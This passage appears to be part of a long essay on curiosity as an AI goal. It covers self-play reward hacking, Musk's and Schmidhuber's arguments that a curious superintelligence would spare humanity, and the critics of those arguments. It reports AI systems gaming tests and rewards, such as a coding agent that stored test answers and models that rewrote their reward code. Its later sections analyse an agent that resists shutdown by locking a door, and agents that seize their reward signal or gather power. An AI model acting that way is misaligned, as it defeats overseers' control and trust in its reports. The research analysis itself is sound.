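Some systems have no answer key. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), the solver makes several attempts at each arithmetic or algebra problem, and an attempt earns 1 if it matches the most common answer. The setter earns 1 if some attempts agree and others don't, and 0 if all agree or all differ. A badly worded question with two possible readings could split the attempts between two answers and earn the setter the full reward.

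Training the solver to agree with the majority should eventually end the split, but the setter could then write another ambiguous question. Chen and colleagues do not report this happening. In their experiments, accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations.

### Removing the filter on problems

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest measured parallel to a noisy TV. The setter writes a Python program with an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. The setter's reward is 1 − s, so it rises as the output becomes less predictable. Normally a filter runs each program twice and admits it to the training pool only if it works and prints the same thing both times. Pu and colleagues compared this filter with admitting every program the software could parse.

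They also varied how the solver earned its reward, and repeated the experiment in a simple arithmetic language where every valid program has exactly one possible output. The table gives final accuracy for two of the combinations they tested:

| Solver earns reward for | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Simple language, filter on | Simple language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the real output | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
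| Agreeing with its other attempts | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

Before self-play, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the simple language. Removing the filter in Python therefore destroyed even the ability the model started with.

Training collapsed for different reasons in the two rows. When the solver had to match the real output, the setter produced programs whose output depended on random internal settings, the display of decimal numbers or side effects. These ambiguous programs filled the pool, and the solver could not learn from them. In the simple language, which rules out ambiguity, the same solver stayed near its starting accuracy without a filter. This contrast is good evidence that ambiguous programs caused the collapse. It is less clear that the setter favored them the way a curious agent favors static, because the results don't show whether they earned it more reward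 than programs that were hard but unambiguous.

The solver rewarded for agreement failed in the opposite way. Its attempts converged on the same answer, right or wrong, which earned the maximum reward with near-zero accuracy. This resembles the imaginary agent that programmed its delusion box to print something predictable. The same failure occurred in the simple language, so randomness was not the cause.

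Pu and colleagues also let a fixed share of the rejected programs through the filter while rewarding the solver for agreement. Accuracy was 0.674 when none got through and 0.651 when 20% did, but 0.004 when 40% did. They conclude that controlling which problems enter training matters more than adjusting the reward, because without the filter, no reward they tried prevented the collapse in Python.

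Late in training, fewer than 1% of the setter's proposals passed the strict filter and entered the pool, and the solver stopped improving after it ran out of stored problems.

### What a checker can't rule out

Running a program twice catches random output, but not fixed output that the solver can't work out. For example, a program could scramble a sentence with a cryptographic hash function and print the first bit of the result. The bit is the same on every run, but a solver that can't do the calculation has to guess, and will be right about half the time. Each new sentence would give the setter another such problem. Like the digits of π on a screen, these problems would be a noisy TV only for a solver too weak to compute them. This case is hypothetical, and the solvers in Pu and colleagues' filtered runs did learn.

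Researchers have measured a related failure in theorem proving, where Lean software checks every proof. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that problem setters rewarded only according to the solve rate drift towards artificially complicated problems that don't help the solver, and learning levels off. The problems are valid and the accepted proofs are correct, so Lean doesn't reject them. Bailey and colleagues add a third model that scores each problem for relevance.

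*Self-Play SWE-RL* is a method for training software agents, and its designers argue that the weakness is general. An appendix to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) considers setter rewards of the form

sᵃ(1 − s)ᵇ

Such a reward is highest at a single solve rate between 0 and 1, which is one half if a equals b. A capable enough setter can reach that rate with problems that teach the solver nothing useful, because the setter's reward doesn't depend on the solver learning anything. Chess doesn't have this weakness, because a player has to improve to keep winning against an improving opponent. The appendix is a theoretical argument, and its recommendations are to tie problems closely to real material and to limit the amount of self-play.

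### Paying the setter for moving the solver

Curiosity researchers dealt with prediction error that never goes away by rewarding the fall in error instead. The self-play equivalent is to reward the setter for how much the solver improves. A system called SOAR does this directly by training a copy of the solver on a batch of proposed problems, testing the copy on separate reference problems, and using the gain in accuracy as the setter's reward. This takes a lot of compute because every batch needs its own training runs.

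*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the trial training with an estimate. Training on a problem changes the solver's internal numbers, θ, in a direction set by the gradient g, which measures how the solver's error on that problem responds to each number. If L is the solver's error on the reference problems and η is the size of the training step, the progress from one step is

L(θ) − L(θ − ηg) ≈ η × (g · g_ref)

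where g_ref is the gradient for the reference problems. Large gradients would inflate this product, so the setter's reward is only the cosine of the angle between g and g_ref. It is 1 if training on the new problem would push the solver in exactly the direction that the reference problems require, 0 if the directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Measuring progress on separate problems also avoids the false progress that coin flips can give a curious agent. If a solver already gives heads a probability of one half, heads and tails would push it in opposite directions, so the reward for a coin problem should average about zero. The experiments did not test this because their checkers accepted only verified problems.

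In coding self-play, the reference was a set of 32 maths problems that were not shown to the setter. The new reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 percentage points on coding benchmarks and 2.7 on maths, averaged over three runs each. Part of the maths gain may have come from the choice of reference, which steered the setter towards maths. Computing the gradients made each training step about a third slower. After 69 GPU-hours of training with each reward, the new reward led by only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on maths.

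The setter could also game the progress reward. In a theorem-proving version, the setter received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that proof served as the reference. The easiest way to match the reference was to repeat the theorem. After 75 rounds, 96% of the problems eligible for the reward were near-copies of the given theorem, many with only the names changed. Lean could not prevent this copying, since a renamed theorem is still true and its proof is still correct. With the difficulty reward, near-copies had fallen below 1% by round 40.

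The remedy was to multiply the reward by a novelty factor, defined as 1 minus the share of tokens that the new problem and the original have in common. Near-copies then stayed below 0.5% from round 60 on. After 150 rounds, training with the combined reward had proved 2,031 of 3,323 theorems, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward, and it had reached 2,010 with 40% less computing. In a separate comparison, novelty alone did worse than the difficulty reward. Each method was run only once, so the small differences between them may be due to chance, but the jump to 96% copies is too large to explain that way.

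## The claim that a curious superintelligence would protect humanity

Schmidhuber and Musk have both argued that a superintelligence with a strong desire to learn would have good reason to leave people alive, because people are among the most complex things it could study.

The claim could fail because engineers can't build such an AI. It could also fail if they succeed, because an AI that wants to learn about the world may learn more by using the Earth for something other than keeping people on it. To judge the second possibility separately, suppose that the AI's curiosity works as intended, so that it loses interest in static and doesn't set itself pointless puzzles.

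### Schmidhuber's forecast

In a 2017 interview with the Indian newspaper The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, Schmidhuber said he would be very surprised if AIs smarter than people did not appear within a few decades. He said these AIs would be "super interested in us and their origins" until they understood life and civilisation.

He did not expect the interest to last. In the long run, he said, AIs would be "much more interested in others of their kind". They would spread to wherever there were resources, and because space has about a billion times more sunlight than the Earth, most would emigrate and have little to do with people.

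The fading of interest follows from his own theory, since a civilisation that an AI fully understood would earn it no more compression progress.

Schmidhuber's reassurance about the later period therefore rests on a lack of competition between AIs and people, not on curiosity. When the interviewer asked whether people might go the way of the Neanderthals, he answered that people are much smarter than frogs, yet there are still lots of frogs. In his view, the beings to fear are those who share your goals and compete with you for the same things. He conceded that people have accidentally exterminated many species, including some they never knew existed. Curiosity would give an AI that had lost interest in people no reason to avoid a similar accident.

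### Musk's argument since 2023

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated mission of understanding the universe. Scott Alexander's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes Musk's early explanation of the company's safety plan. Musk said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. The best safety measure he could think of was to make the AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He argued that such an AI would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", in the same way that the Earth is much more interesting than Mars.

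He preferred this to programming morality into the AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to hold a value might flip to the opposite one. Alexander sees little evidence that this happens. He also points out that curiosity could flip too, which would produce an AI that prefers moon dust to cities.

Musk gave a fuller version in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe. His argument runs roughly as follows:

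1. To understand the universe, an AI has to exist and be curious.
2. Understanding also takes intelligence and, Musk thinks, consciousness. The AI should therefore want more intelligence in the universe, and more kinds of it.
3. One of the things a curious AI will try to understand is where humanity is going.
4. Eliminating humanity would yield only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, and the AI would "lose the information associated with humanity".
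5. The AI therefore does better to let humanity continue.

Musk said that these were probabilities and not certainties.

Musk returned to the argument in a conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson, the first episode of the podcast *The Builders*. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) announced its premiere for 20 October 2026. Two Chinese outlets, TMTPost and Huxiu, published edited translations that month, both under titles beginning *马斯克最新访谈* ("Musk's latest interview"). In both, Musk argues that a curious AI would want people to flourish so that it could see what they become, and that a humanity living on many planets is more interesting than a universe without people. InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Без грошей і роботи* (2026), reports the same argument.

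Isaacson also asked whether AI would take control. Musk doubted that people could give orders to something up to a million times more intelligent than they are, but he thought it might have no interest in ruling them, just as people don't manage the daily lives of chimpanzees in the jungle.

One reason for hope is that the AI would take a close interest in people and want them to thrive, and the other is that it would hardly think about them. In Schmidhuber's account, the interest comes first and the indifference later, whereas Musk offers both reasons without explaining how they fit together.

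### The case at full strength

The two men's arguments are stronger together. To understand the universe, an AI has to study its most complicated parts. An AI that has studied a million similar rocks learns almost nothing from the next one, but a civilisation keeps inventing languages, machines and ideas, so it may go on supplying new regularities for a long time.

Life on Earth is also irreplaceable, because an AI that destroyed it could not rerun its almost four billion years of history. A curious AI should be reluctant to destroy something it has only begun to understand, just as an ideal information seeker avoids traps it can't escape. This holds even if the AI doesn't yet know what questions it will want to ask.

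Finally, the AI would give up very little by sparing people. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the AI could leave the planet alone and still collect all the rest.

The argument's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on the AI liking people or sharing their morality, so nobody has to settle which morality is right before building the AI. But the AI then protects people only as far as protecting them is a good way to learn.

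### Fruit flies and control groups

Alexander objects that studying something is different from caring for it. He writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit ...".

A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and experiment on them. It might also care about only one part of human life. Alexander suggests that if fingerprints turned out to be the most complex thing about people and their food culture the simplest, the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge. None of these outcomes would require the AI's curiosity to malfunction.

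Defenders can answer that interfering with people would spoil the data. An AI that kept people in tanks would mostly learn how people behave in captivity. To learn how languages change, or what a civilisation does when it reaches other planets, it would have to let people live their own lives. It might even have to hide, since people behave differently when they know someone is watching. The curious AI Musk describes would want to see how humanity develops, which it couldn't do if it controlled that development.

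Curiosity gives a superintelligence a good reason not to confine everyone, but it protects humanity better than it protects individual people. Observation shows which things occur together, but an experiment is often the quickest way to find out which causes which. If lonely people die younger, for example, loneliness may shorten their lives, or illness may make them lonely. An AI could look for natural events that separate the two explanations, or it could isolate some healthy people at random and see whether they die sooner than those it left alone.

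The AI would not need many subjects for its experiments. A random sample of about 9,600 people is enough to estimate a percentage to within one point, with 95% confidence. An experiment of that size would leave more than 99.999% of the world's eight billion people undisturbed. An AI that values observing people undisturbed therefore has a reason to keep its experiments small or secret, but not to avoid them.

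The same arithmetic weakens the case for keeping everyone else. For many questions, the AI would learn almost as much from a million undisturbed people as from eight billion, though some questions about whole economies or civilisations need very large populations.

Patel raised the example of chimpanzees before Musk used it with Isaacson. Patel said that people are trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people could exterminate all chimpanzees but have made protected zones for them instead.

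Chimpanzees are a poor test of whether curiosity alone protects a species, because people also protect them out of sympathy and moral concern, which Musk's argument is not supposed to rely on. Laboratories used chimpanzees in medical experiments for decades, and ethical objections did much to end those experiments. Even with that concern, chimpanzees are endangered, mainly because people hunt them and clear their forests.

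Greater interest in people would not necessarily make them safer. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asks whether people would have a good time if an AI arranged humanity to be as interesting as possible. Such an AI might find wars and disasters more interesting than a contented village. It may neglect people if its interest in them is weak, but a stronger interest may lead it to rearrange their lives.

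### When people stop being interesting

Alexander, like Schmidhuber, expects the AI's interest to fade. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to other experiments, such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

The argument depends on humanity continuing to teach the AI more than any other use of the Earth would. Suppose an AI learns 100 units from watching humanity in the first year and 10% less in each year after that, while the best other use of the Earth would teach it 5 units a year. After 29 years, watching humanity would teach it less than 5 units a year, so it would learn more by using the planet for something else.

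Now suppose that people also do enough new things each year to teach the AI another 6 units. Watching them always yields at least 6 units a year, so the AI leaves them alone. Musk's argument needs something like this second version, in which people keep giving the AI new things to learn. He can reasonably point out that people have surprised each other for thousands of years.

However, people surprise each other partly because their minds are limited. A superintelligence might see a new style of music or a change of government as a variation on something it had understood long before. Nobody knows how quickly people would stop surprising it. Schmidhuber, who developed a theory of curiosity, expects AIs to be interested mostly in each other.

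In the Isaacson conversation, Musk says that if the universe is a simulation, whoever runs it will cut off the boring versions, so the important thing is not to become dull. A curious superintelligence would have similar power over people, who would have to stay interesting by a standard they did not choose and might not understand.

Another objection, from Mowshowitz, is that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". An AI that wanted a complete and certain picture of the universe could get one sooner by simplifying the universe. Alexander describes an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and destroys the solar system, because nothing about an empty one is unknown.

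Suppose a curious superintelligence thinks there is an even chance that people will settle Mars. It would learn 1 bit by waiting to see. Killing everyone would close the question but teach it nothing, because it would have caused the outcome itself. The AI should therefore wait if it values learning, but not if it values having no open questions.

Musk's phrase "understand the universe" fits both goals, so the objection is strong against some versions of his plan but doesn't refute one based on information gain.

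### Better subjects than people

Even if people stay interesting to an AI, something else might interest it more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had criticised Schmidhuber's proposal in person in 2009, makes this argument with Nate Soares in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think an AI with a drive for interesting things could almost certainly find more interesting uses for people's matter and energy. In their view, it might build other minds to study or talk to, but the most fascinating possible minds would hardly ever be human.

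Alexander imagines intelligent lizard-people. After studying human happiness for a thousand years, he suggests, an AI might well find the lizard-people more appealing.

Patel asked Musk whether people, even if they are more interesting than rocks, are as interesting as what an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that variety matters as well as quantity, because a few more identical robots would teach the AI almost nothing, whereas losing humanity would remove a whole kind of mind.

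Patel and Mowshowitz both point out that the robots need not be identical. Patel suggested a million different varieties, with people staying on Earth and the robots taking other star systems. Musk did not dispute this scenario and said only that he doubted people would be in control. Mowshowitz adds that an AI maximizing its goal would compare humanity with every alternative, not only with rocks or copies of one robot.

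Schmidhuber's remark about space gives defenders of the claim a better answer than Musk's. The AI could build lizard-people elsewhere, so it wouldn't have to choose between them and people. It might fill the rest of the solar system with invented minds before it considered using the Earth, and by then it might learn very little from adding one more planet of them.

Suppose the amount the AI learns from invented minds grows with the natural logarithm of the energy it spends on them, so that each doubling of the energy adds about 0.69 units. If the AI already uses all the sunlight that misses the Earth, taking the Earth's share would add less than a billionth of a unit. People would be worth keeping if they taught the AI more than that.

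The answer fails if learning grows in proportion to the energy. The AI then learns as much from each extra planet's worth of invented minds as from the one before, so for curiosity to protect them, people have to be more informative than the best minds it could build with their planet's resources. No one knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Diminishing returns seem likely for minds of similar kinds, but an AI that could keep inventing new kinds might not reach them for a very long time.

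Even with diminishing returns, the AI might have other uses for the Earth, such as the particle accelerator that Alexander imagines it building from the planet's atoms. People would have to teach it more than any of these uses would, although the AI could also build most of the machines elsewhere.

### Records, scans and simulations

Defenders who argue that humans are irreplaceable data assume that preserving the data requires keeping people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this. They think an AI is very unlikely to care specifically about keeping its history alive, but if it did, it might store people's brains or record the arrangement of their atoms in a digital file.

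Alexander predicts something similar. A maximally curious AI would scan everyone, destroy their bodies as inconvenient and use the scans to run simulations. Most of these would be crude, because a simplified person takes less computation to simulate. The city-management game *SimCity* represents each citizen as a set of preferences about traffic, and an AI interested only in general principles might not need much more detail. The AI would not care whether the simulated people were conscious.

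A defender can answer that a scan may leave something out. The AI can't be sure which details will matter for later questions, but it can go back and check while the original still exists. This is a strong reason to delay any destruction, but it weakens as scanning improves, and a superintelligence would probably be good at judging when its scans were accurate enough.

A scan also contains only the past, while Musk's AI is supposed to be curious about what humanity will become. The AI could simulate thousands of possible futures from the same starting point, but it could not be sure that any of them was the one that would have happened.

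How much this matters depends on what the AI is curious about. If it wants to know how intelligent life tends to develop, a thousand simulated histories will teach it more than one real one, provided the simulations are accurate. It could also run them faster and restart them with one detail changed. But to learn what happens to this particular civilisation, it would have to observe the real one.

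People can be curious about a general kind of thing, as a physicist is who is usually content with any electron, or about an individual, as a biographer is. The argument that a curious AI would keep people alive depends on its curiosity being more like the biographer's. Neither the aim of understanding the universe nor the measures of curiosity that researchers have developed ensures this. For instance, an AI rewarded for compression progress will prefer a general law that shortens its records of a million civilisations to the details of one.

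### Curiosity alone or with other goals

Patel told Musk that he seemed to be a kind of doomer whose only hope is that AI will keep people around because they are interesting. Musk said he was trying to be realistic. He thinks it is foolish to assume that people can stay in control if there is a million times more artificial intelligence than biological intelligence, so the best they can do is try to give the AI good values.

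Musk is therefore partly arguing that curiosity is safer than any alternative, even if it isn't completely safe. Alexander prefers an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be as curious as possible and, if it began dissecting people, order it to stop. An AI with curiosity as its final goal would have no reason to obey. Musk could reply that no superintelligence will take orders for long, but then the goal people give it at the start matters even more, because they can't correct it later.

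Alexander is sympathetic to much of the plan. He shares Musk's unease about companies writing one group's morality into an AI, and he thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, but he objects to making that goal the whole plan.

Musk doesn't consistently rely on curiosity alone either. He told Patel that he would remind Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness, and he said variety of consciousness was worth maximizing. Neither goal follows from wanting to understand the universe. Mowshowitz notes that if understanding requires conscious minds, the AIs Musk expects would qualify, so those minds need not be human.

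On 1 December 2026, Musk went further on *God Coded*, a Tablet magazine podcast. According to Huxiu's translation of the interview, he suggested that an AI could aim to maximize the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. An AI with that goal would have a reason to protect people even after it had learned everything it could from them. If it were also curious, its designers would have to decide which goal takes priority when it could learn something by imprisoning a few thousand people.

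## What the failures show about curiosity as the goal of a powerful AI

Musk's argument needs an AI whose curiosity works as intended. The failures of curious agents in mazes, games and language model training are a reason to doubt that engineers could build one. Written out as an inference, the doubt looks like this:

1. To make curiosity an AI's goal, engineers have to turn it into something precise, such as a formula for a reward.
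2. The precise versions that researchers have tried reach their maximum, the highest possible score, through behaviour the designers did not want.
3. The stronger an optimizer is, the closer it comes to the maximum.
4. A powerful AI built to be curious may therefore pursue something other than understanding the world or keeping people alive.

Engineers can't avoid step 1, and the everyday meaning of "curiosity" doesn't tell them which formula to write. Psychologists have the same problem. *The Curious U*, which compares theories of human curiosity, notes that one of them, that people seek learning progress, has no standard specification and fits several different mechanisms. If engineers trained an AI on people's ratings of how curious its behaviour looks instead of writing a formula, the ratings would be the reward, and behaviour that only looks curious would earn it too.

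Step 2 is better supported for some curiosity rewards than for others. The alarm example proves it for surprisal and visit counts, because the best policy there watches a random display instead of finding out whether the alarm will ring. For compression progress, the support is a thought experiment, the million-bit seed. The Atari agent that went back and forth between two rooms shows only what one trained agent did, and that behavior may not have earned the most reward possible. An agent that loses track of unexplored places misses reward it could have had, so a stronger optimizer would do better there. Information gain is an exception to step 2, at least when the number of possible worlds is finite, because the policies that maximize it explore well.

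### Whether stronger optimizers exploit more

The reasoning behind step 3 is that an agent that considers more plans is more likely to find a trick that earns a huge reward, such as the encryption device. Suppose one plan in a million uses such a trick. An agent that considers 1,000 plans at random has a 0.1% chance of finding one, while an agent that considers ten million has a chance of more than 99.99%. A capable AI would search by reasoning instead of at random, and it could carry out plans that a weaker one can't, so it should find the trick sooner.

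Experiments with language models support this only in part. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to a whole operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that combined several features. A program that met the specification would pass both sets, so the researchers measured gaming as

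gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had zero. Longer search did not close the gap, and in several set-ups it made the worst cases worse. The gap also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the test inputs.

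The smaller gaps of stronger models are weaker evidence against step 3 than they seem, because the gap includes plain incompetence as well as gaming. A weak model that can't build a working database will fail the hidden tests even if it never looks for a shortcut. The results do show that ability helps a model do what its user wanted, as well as find tricks.

Comparing closely related models with different amounts of reinforcement learning is more informative. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning, 13.9% of the time. This is one pair of models on one benchmark, and *EvalSafetyGap* declines to infer from such rates that larger models cheat more. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that training directly on a reward reliably raised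 the visible score but did not improve a hidden measure of safety, and sometimes made it worse.

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the two scores diverge gradually. Early in training, a higher reward goes with better answers. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards answers of a kind that was rare in the scoring system's training data.

It is less clear how often this would happen outside experiments designed to reveal it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses models trained on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some then rewrote the code that computed their reward, which nobody had trained them to do, and further training did not fully stop it. But they did this less than 1% of the time, and the course of training was artificial. This evidence therefore supports step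 3 better as a claim about training hard on one flawed reward than as a claim about ability in general.

### Better measures of curiosity

Defenders of curious AI can object that the failures come from crude formulas for curiosity. Schmidhuber's theory already deals with static. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, the agent gets bored with whatever seems likely to remain incompressible, and even with patterns it could learn if learning them would take more effort than learning something else.

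This objection is right about static. In theory, an agent that maximizes information gain is not drawn to static, and practical methods have improved a lot since 2017. Hou and colleagues still describe exploring well near a noisy TV as an open problem, and they point out that most existing filters need either strong assumptions about the environment or large amounts of data to recognize noise. Further research may overcome these engineering difficulties.

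But a filter for static doesn't solve the problem of the encryption device, and even a perfect measure of learning would support only half of Musk's argument. The AI would understand the world, but it might study people as scientists study fruit flies, without concern for their welfare.

Better exploration does not make an agent safer either. Cohen and colleagues proved that agents that explore enough to succeed everywhere end up destroyed or incapacitated. They contrast this danger with crashes of self-driving cars, which one could expect to become rarer as AI advances. They consider the problem of exploring safely fundamental and think better AI will not remove it.

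### Knowing that noise teaches nothing

A superintelligence would surely notice that static teaches it nothing, but whether it stopped watching would depend on why it was watching.

Two agents could watch a machine flip coins for different reasons. One wants to learn and overestimates how much the flips can teach it, so it leaves when it discovers the mistake. The other wants surprisal, and each flip gives it 1 bit. Understanding coins better only makes this agent more certain of its reward, and being told that it is learning nothing would give it no reason to leave.

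Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a stranger case in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A superintelligence wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It spends a million years and the resources of a galaxy trying every plausible kind, then makes the best one over and over until the end of time. It "would know, but not care" that a person would find this boring.

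Intelligence corrects an agent's mistakes about how to reach its goal, but it corrects the goal itself only if the agent has some further reason to change it. Many of the practical failures were correctable because researchers wanted to reward learning and used a formula that measured it badly. The trained agent, however, received only the formula as its goal, so it may have no mistake to correct.

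### How people behave around noise

People seem to be a counterexample, since they are curious but few of them stare at static. Psychologists have tested this with games that contain something players can't learn.

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, studied 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, the player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. Three families followed rules of differing difficulty (in one, for example, monsters with a big flame liked fries), and in the fourth the food was random. After 15 practice turns with each family, the players could spend 250 turns however they liked. The researchers told roughly half of them to learn as much as they could about all four families for a later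 test, and let the others simply play.

The players without a test spent 23% of their turns on the random family, close to the 25% that blind choice would give, and 33% on the easiest one. The players preparing for a test spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. They made the most mistakes on that family, so they may well have thought they had the most left to learn about it.

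Ten and colleagues then tried to predict each player's choices from the last 15 guesses about a family. They used the share of correct guesses and learning progress, which is the change in that share between the earlier and later guesses. A model that used both fitted best for more than 70% of players.

Among players who mainly followed learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose families where they made many mistakes. The researchers did not assign these strategies, so another difference between the players may explain part of the result. Hou and colleagues cite the study as the inspiration for their learning-progress reward.

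*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) describes an experiment in which people moved freely between environments that contained noisy but learnable sequences. They were more likely to stay in an environment where they were making learning progress. They chose the next one partly by how much progress they expected and partly by how new it looked.

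In another experiment, novelty distracted people from their goal. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a kind of noisy TV for people. Participants clicked through a network of 61 pictures, with three buttons under each, until they had found a picture of a cash prize five times. Six of the pictures formed a path to the prizes, and two were traps that led back to the start of the path. Partway along the path, one button led into a region of 50 pictures. There, two of the three buttons led to another picture at random, and the third led back to the path.

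Participants knew that the network contained prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the path almost always led to the same prize. The researchers varied how much this prize was worth. Participants had good reason to keep looking for a better prize if they had found the 2-franc one, but none if they had found the 4-franc one.

The 2-franc group searched the longest and spent the most time in the random region. Its searches did not get shorter over the four later rounds, whereas an ideal information seeker's would have. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept returning to the random region, though they could gain nothing there. When participants later drew a map of the network, 30 of the 57 in the analysis drew the whole path correctly, so poor knowledge of the route does not easily explain the detours.

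A model that gives a reward for rarely seen pictures predicted people's choices best, ahead of models based on information gain or surprise. It correctly predicted more than 40% of button presses in the first round and more than 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing.

Modirshanechi and colleagues treat the model, which has about 30 adjustable parameters, as a summary of behaviour, not a proven account of how people think. The 2-franc group was also partly right to keep searching, because better prizes existed. The researchers had excluded four people as inattentive because they took more than three times their group's average number of steps, and these may have been some of the most distracted. The researchers think people fall for this trap and not for static because they control it, as they do when changing channels or scrolling through social media.

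The two experiments suggest that a more capable AI might avoid some failures of curiosity but not others. The players who studied a random monster for a test probably mistook noise for a hard problem, and a smarter player would have noticed sooner. But the people who wandered after finding the 4-franc prize knew what it was worth, and many participants knew the way back to it, so they might have wandered even if they had known more.

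Other motives also limit human curiosity. Someone scrolling through an endless feed eventually gets hungry, falls asleep or has to go to work. An AI whose only final goal was novelty would have no such reason to stop, so the fact that people usually stop is weak evidence that it would too.

### Reinterpreting the goal

A superintelligence could easily work out that its designers had wanted real understanding. But it would adopt that as its goal only if it already cared about their intentions, or if it treated its reward as evidence about a goal it was still trying to discover.

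A powerful AI could judge any change of goal by the goal it has now. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Someone offers to rebuild it to pursue happiness instead. The AI correctly predicts that it would be glad of the change afterwards, but it refuses because the universe would then contain fewer cubes. An AI that maximizes surprisal could likewise refuse to be rebuilt to seek understanding, because it would then spend less time on coin flips.

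People sometimes revise their goals. A man who collects stamps as an investment may come to love their history and stop caring about the price. But he had other values from the beginning, which let him see the change as an improvement. An AI with several conflicting values might also revise some of them on reflection, and the result would depend on the others.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a different problem, which arises when an AI treats its reward as evidence about its goal. Suppose designers send a reward whenever the AI discovers a law of nature. The AI can infer either that its goal is to discover laws or that its goal is to make the reward signal arrive. Both explanations fit every reward it has received, and no later observation can refute the second, because every reward is also a signal arriving. The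 AI then has a reason to seize control of the signal.

Cohen and colleagues analyze an idealized agent, and an AI that can't rule out the second explanation won't necessarily act on it. They also discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including risk-averse AIs and AIs that imitate people, and describe their main worries about each.

A trained AI may also not want its reward at all. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, and the AI might end up valuing genuine understanding. This is probably the strongest form of the hope, since a flawed reward formula would then do less damage. But the same process could leave the AI with some other goal that happened to earn reward during training, so defenders would still need a reason to expect the goal they want.

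### Whether a transfixed agent is harmless

The Atari agent stuck between two rooms hurt nobody, but it didn't know that it was running on a computer that people could switch off. A superintelligence that wanted only to watch static would probably know this, and it might try to stop people from switching it off so that it could keep watching.

Consider an agent that does know this. Its screen gives a reward of 0.25 per step, and at every step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will switch the screen off for good. The expected returns are

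with the risk: 0.25 / (1 − 0.999γ)

without the risk: 0.25 / (1 − γ)

The agent can remove the risk, for example by locking the door, but it earns no reward while doing so. The table shows the maximum number of steps it would spend on this.

| Discount factor γ | Return with the risk | Return without the risk | Most steps worth spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.48 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 22.7 | 25 | 8 |
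| 0.999 | 125 | 250 | 346 |

An agent that gives enough weight to future rewards would stop watching the screen for hundreds of steps to make sure that nobody could interrupt it later, which a short-sighted agent would never do. The weight it gives to future rewards makes the screen so attractive and also gives it a reason to protect its access.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly concludes that agents that maximize their average reward over the long run would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. It suggests, more speculatively, that far-sighted agents would tend to gather nearly all available resources, but adds that nobody yet has a formal account of when this would lead them to disempower others. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the mere prospect of one day controlling its own reward would give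 an AI reasons to preserve itself, hide its intentions and build up power until it could act safely.

Whether the AI would benefit from a bigger screen depends on how its reward is calculated. Squared error adds up over the pixels, so a screen with twice as many independently flickering pixels gives twice the reward. Surprisal grows in the same way. An AI that maximized either would have reason to seek larger screens, better cameras and the energy to run them. If designers capped the reward at what one screen provides, the AI would gain nothing from a second one except a spare, but it would still have reason to protect its screen and power supply.

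The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarizes the conclusion of the 2022 argument about reward signals. Under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

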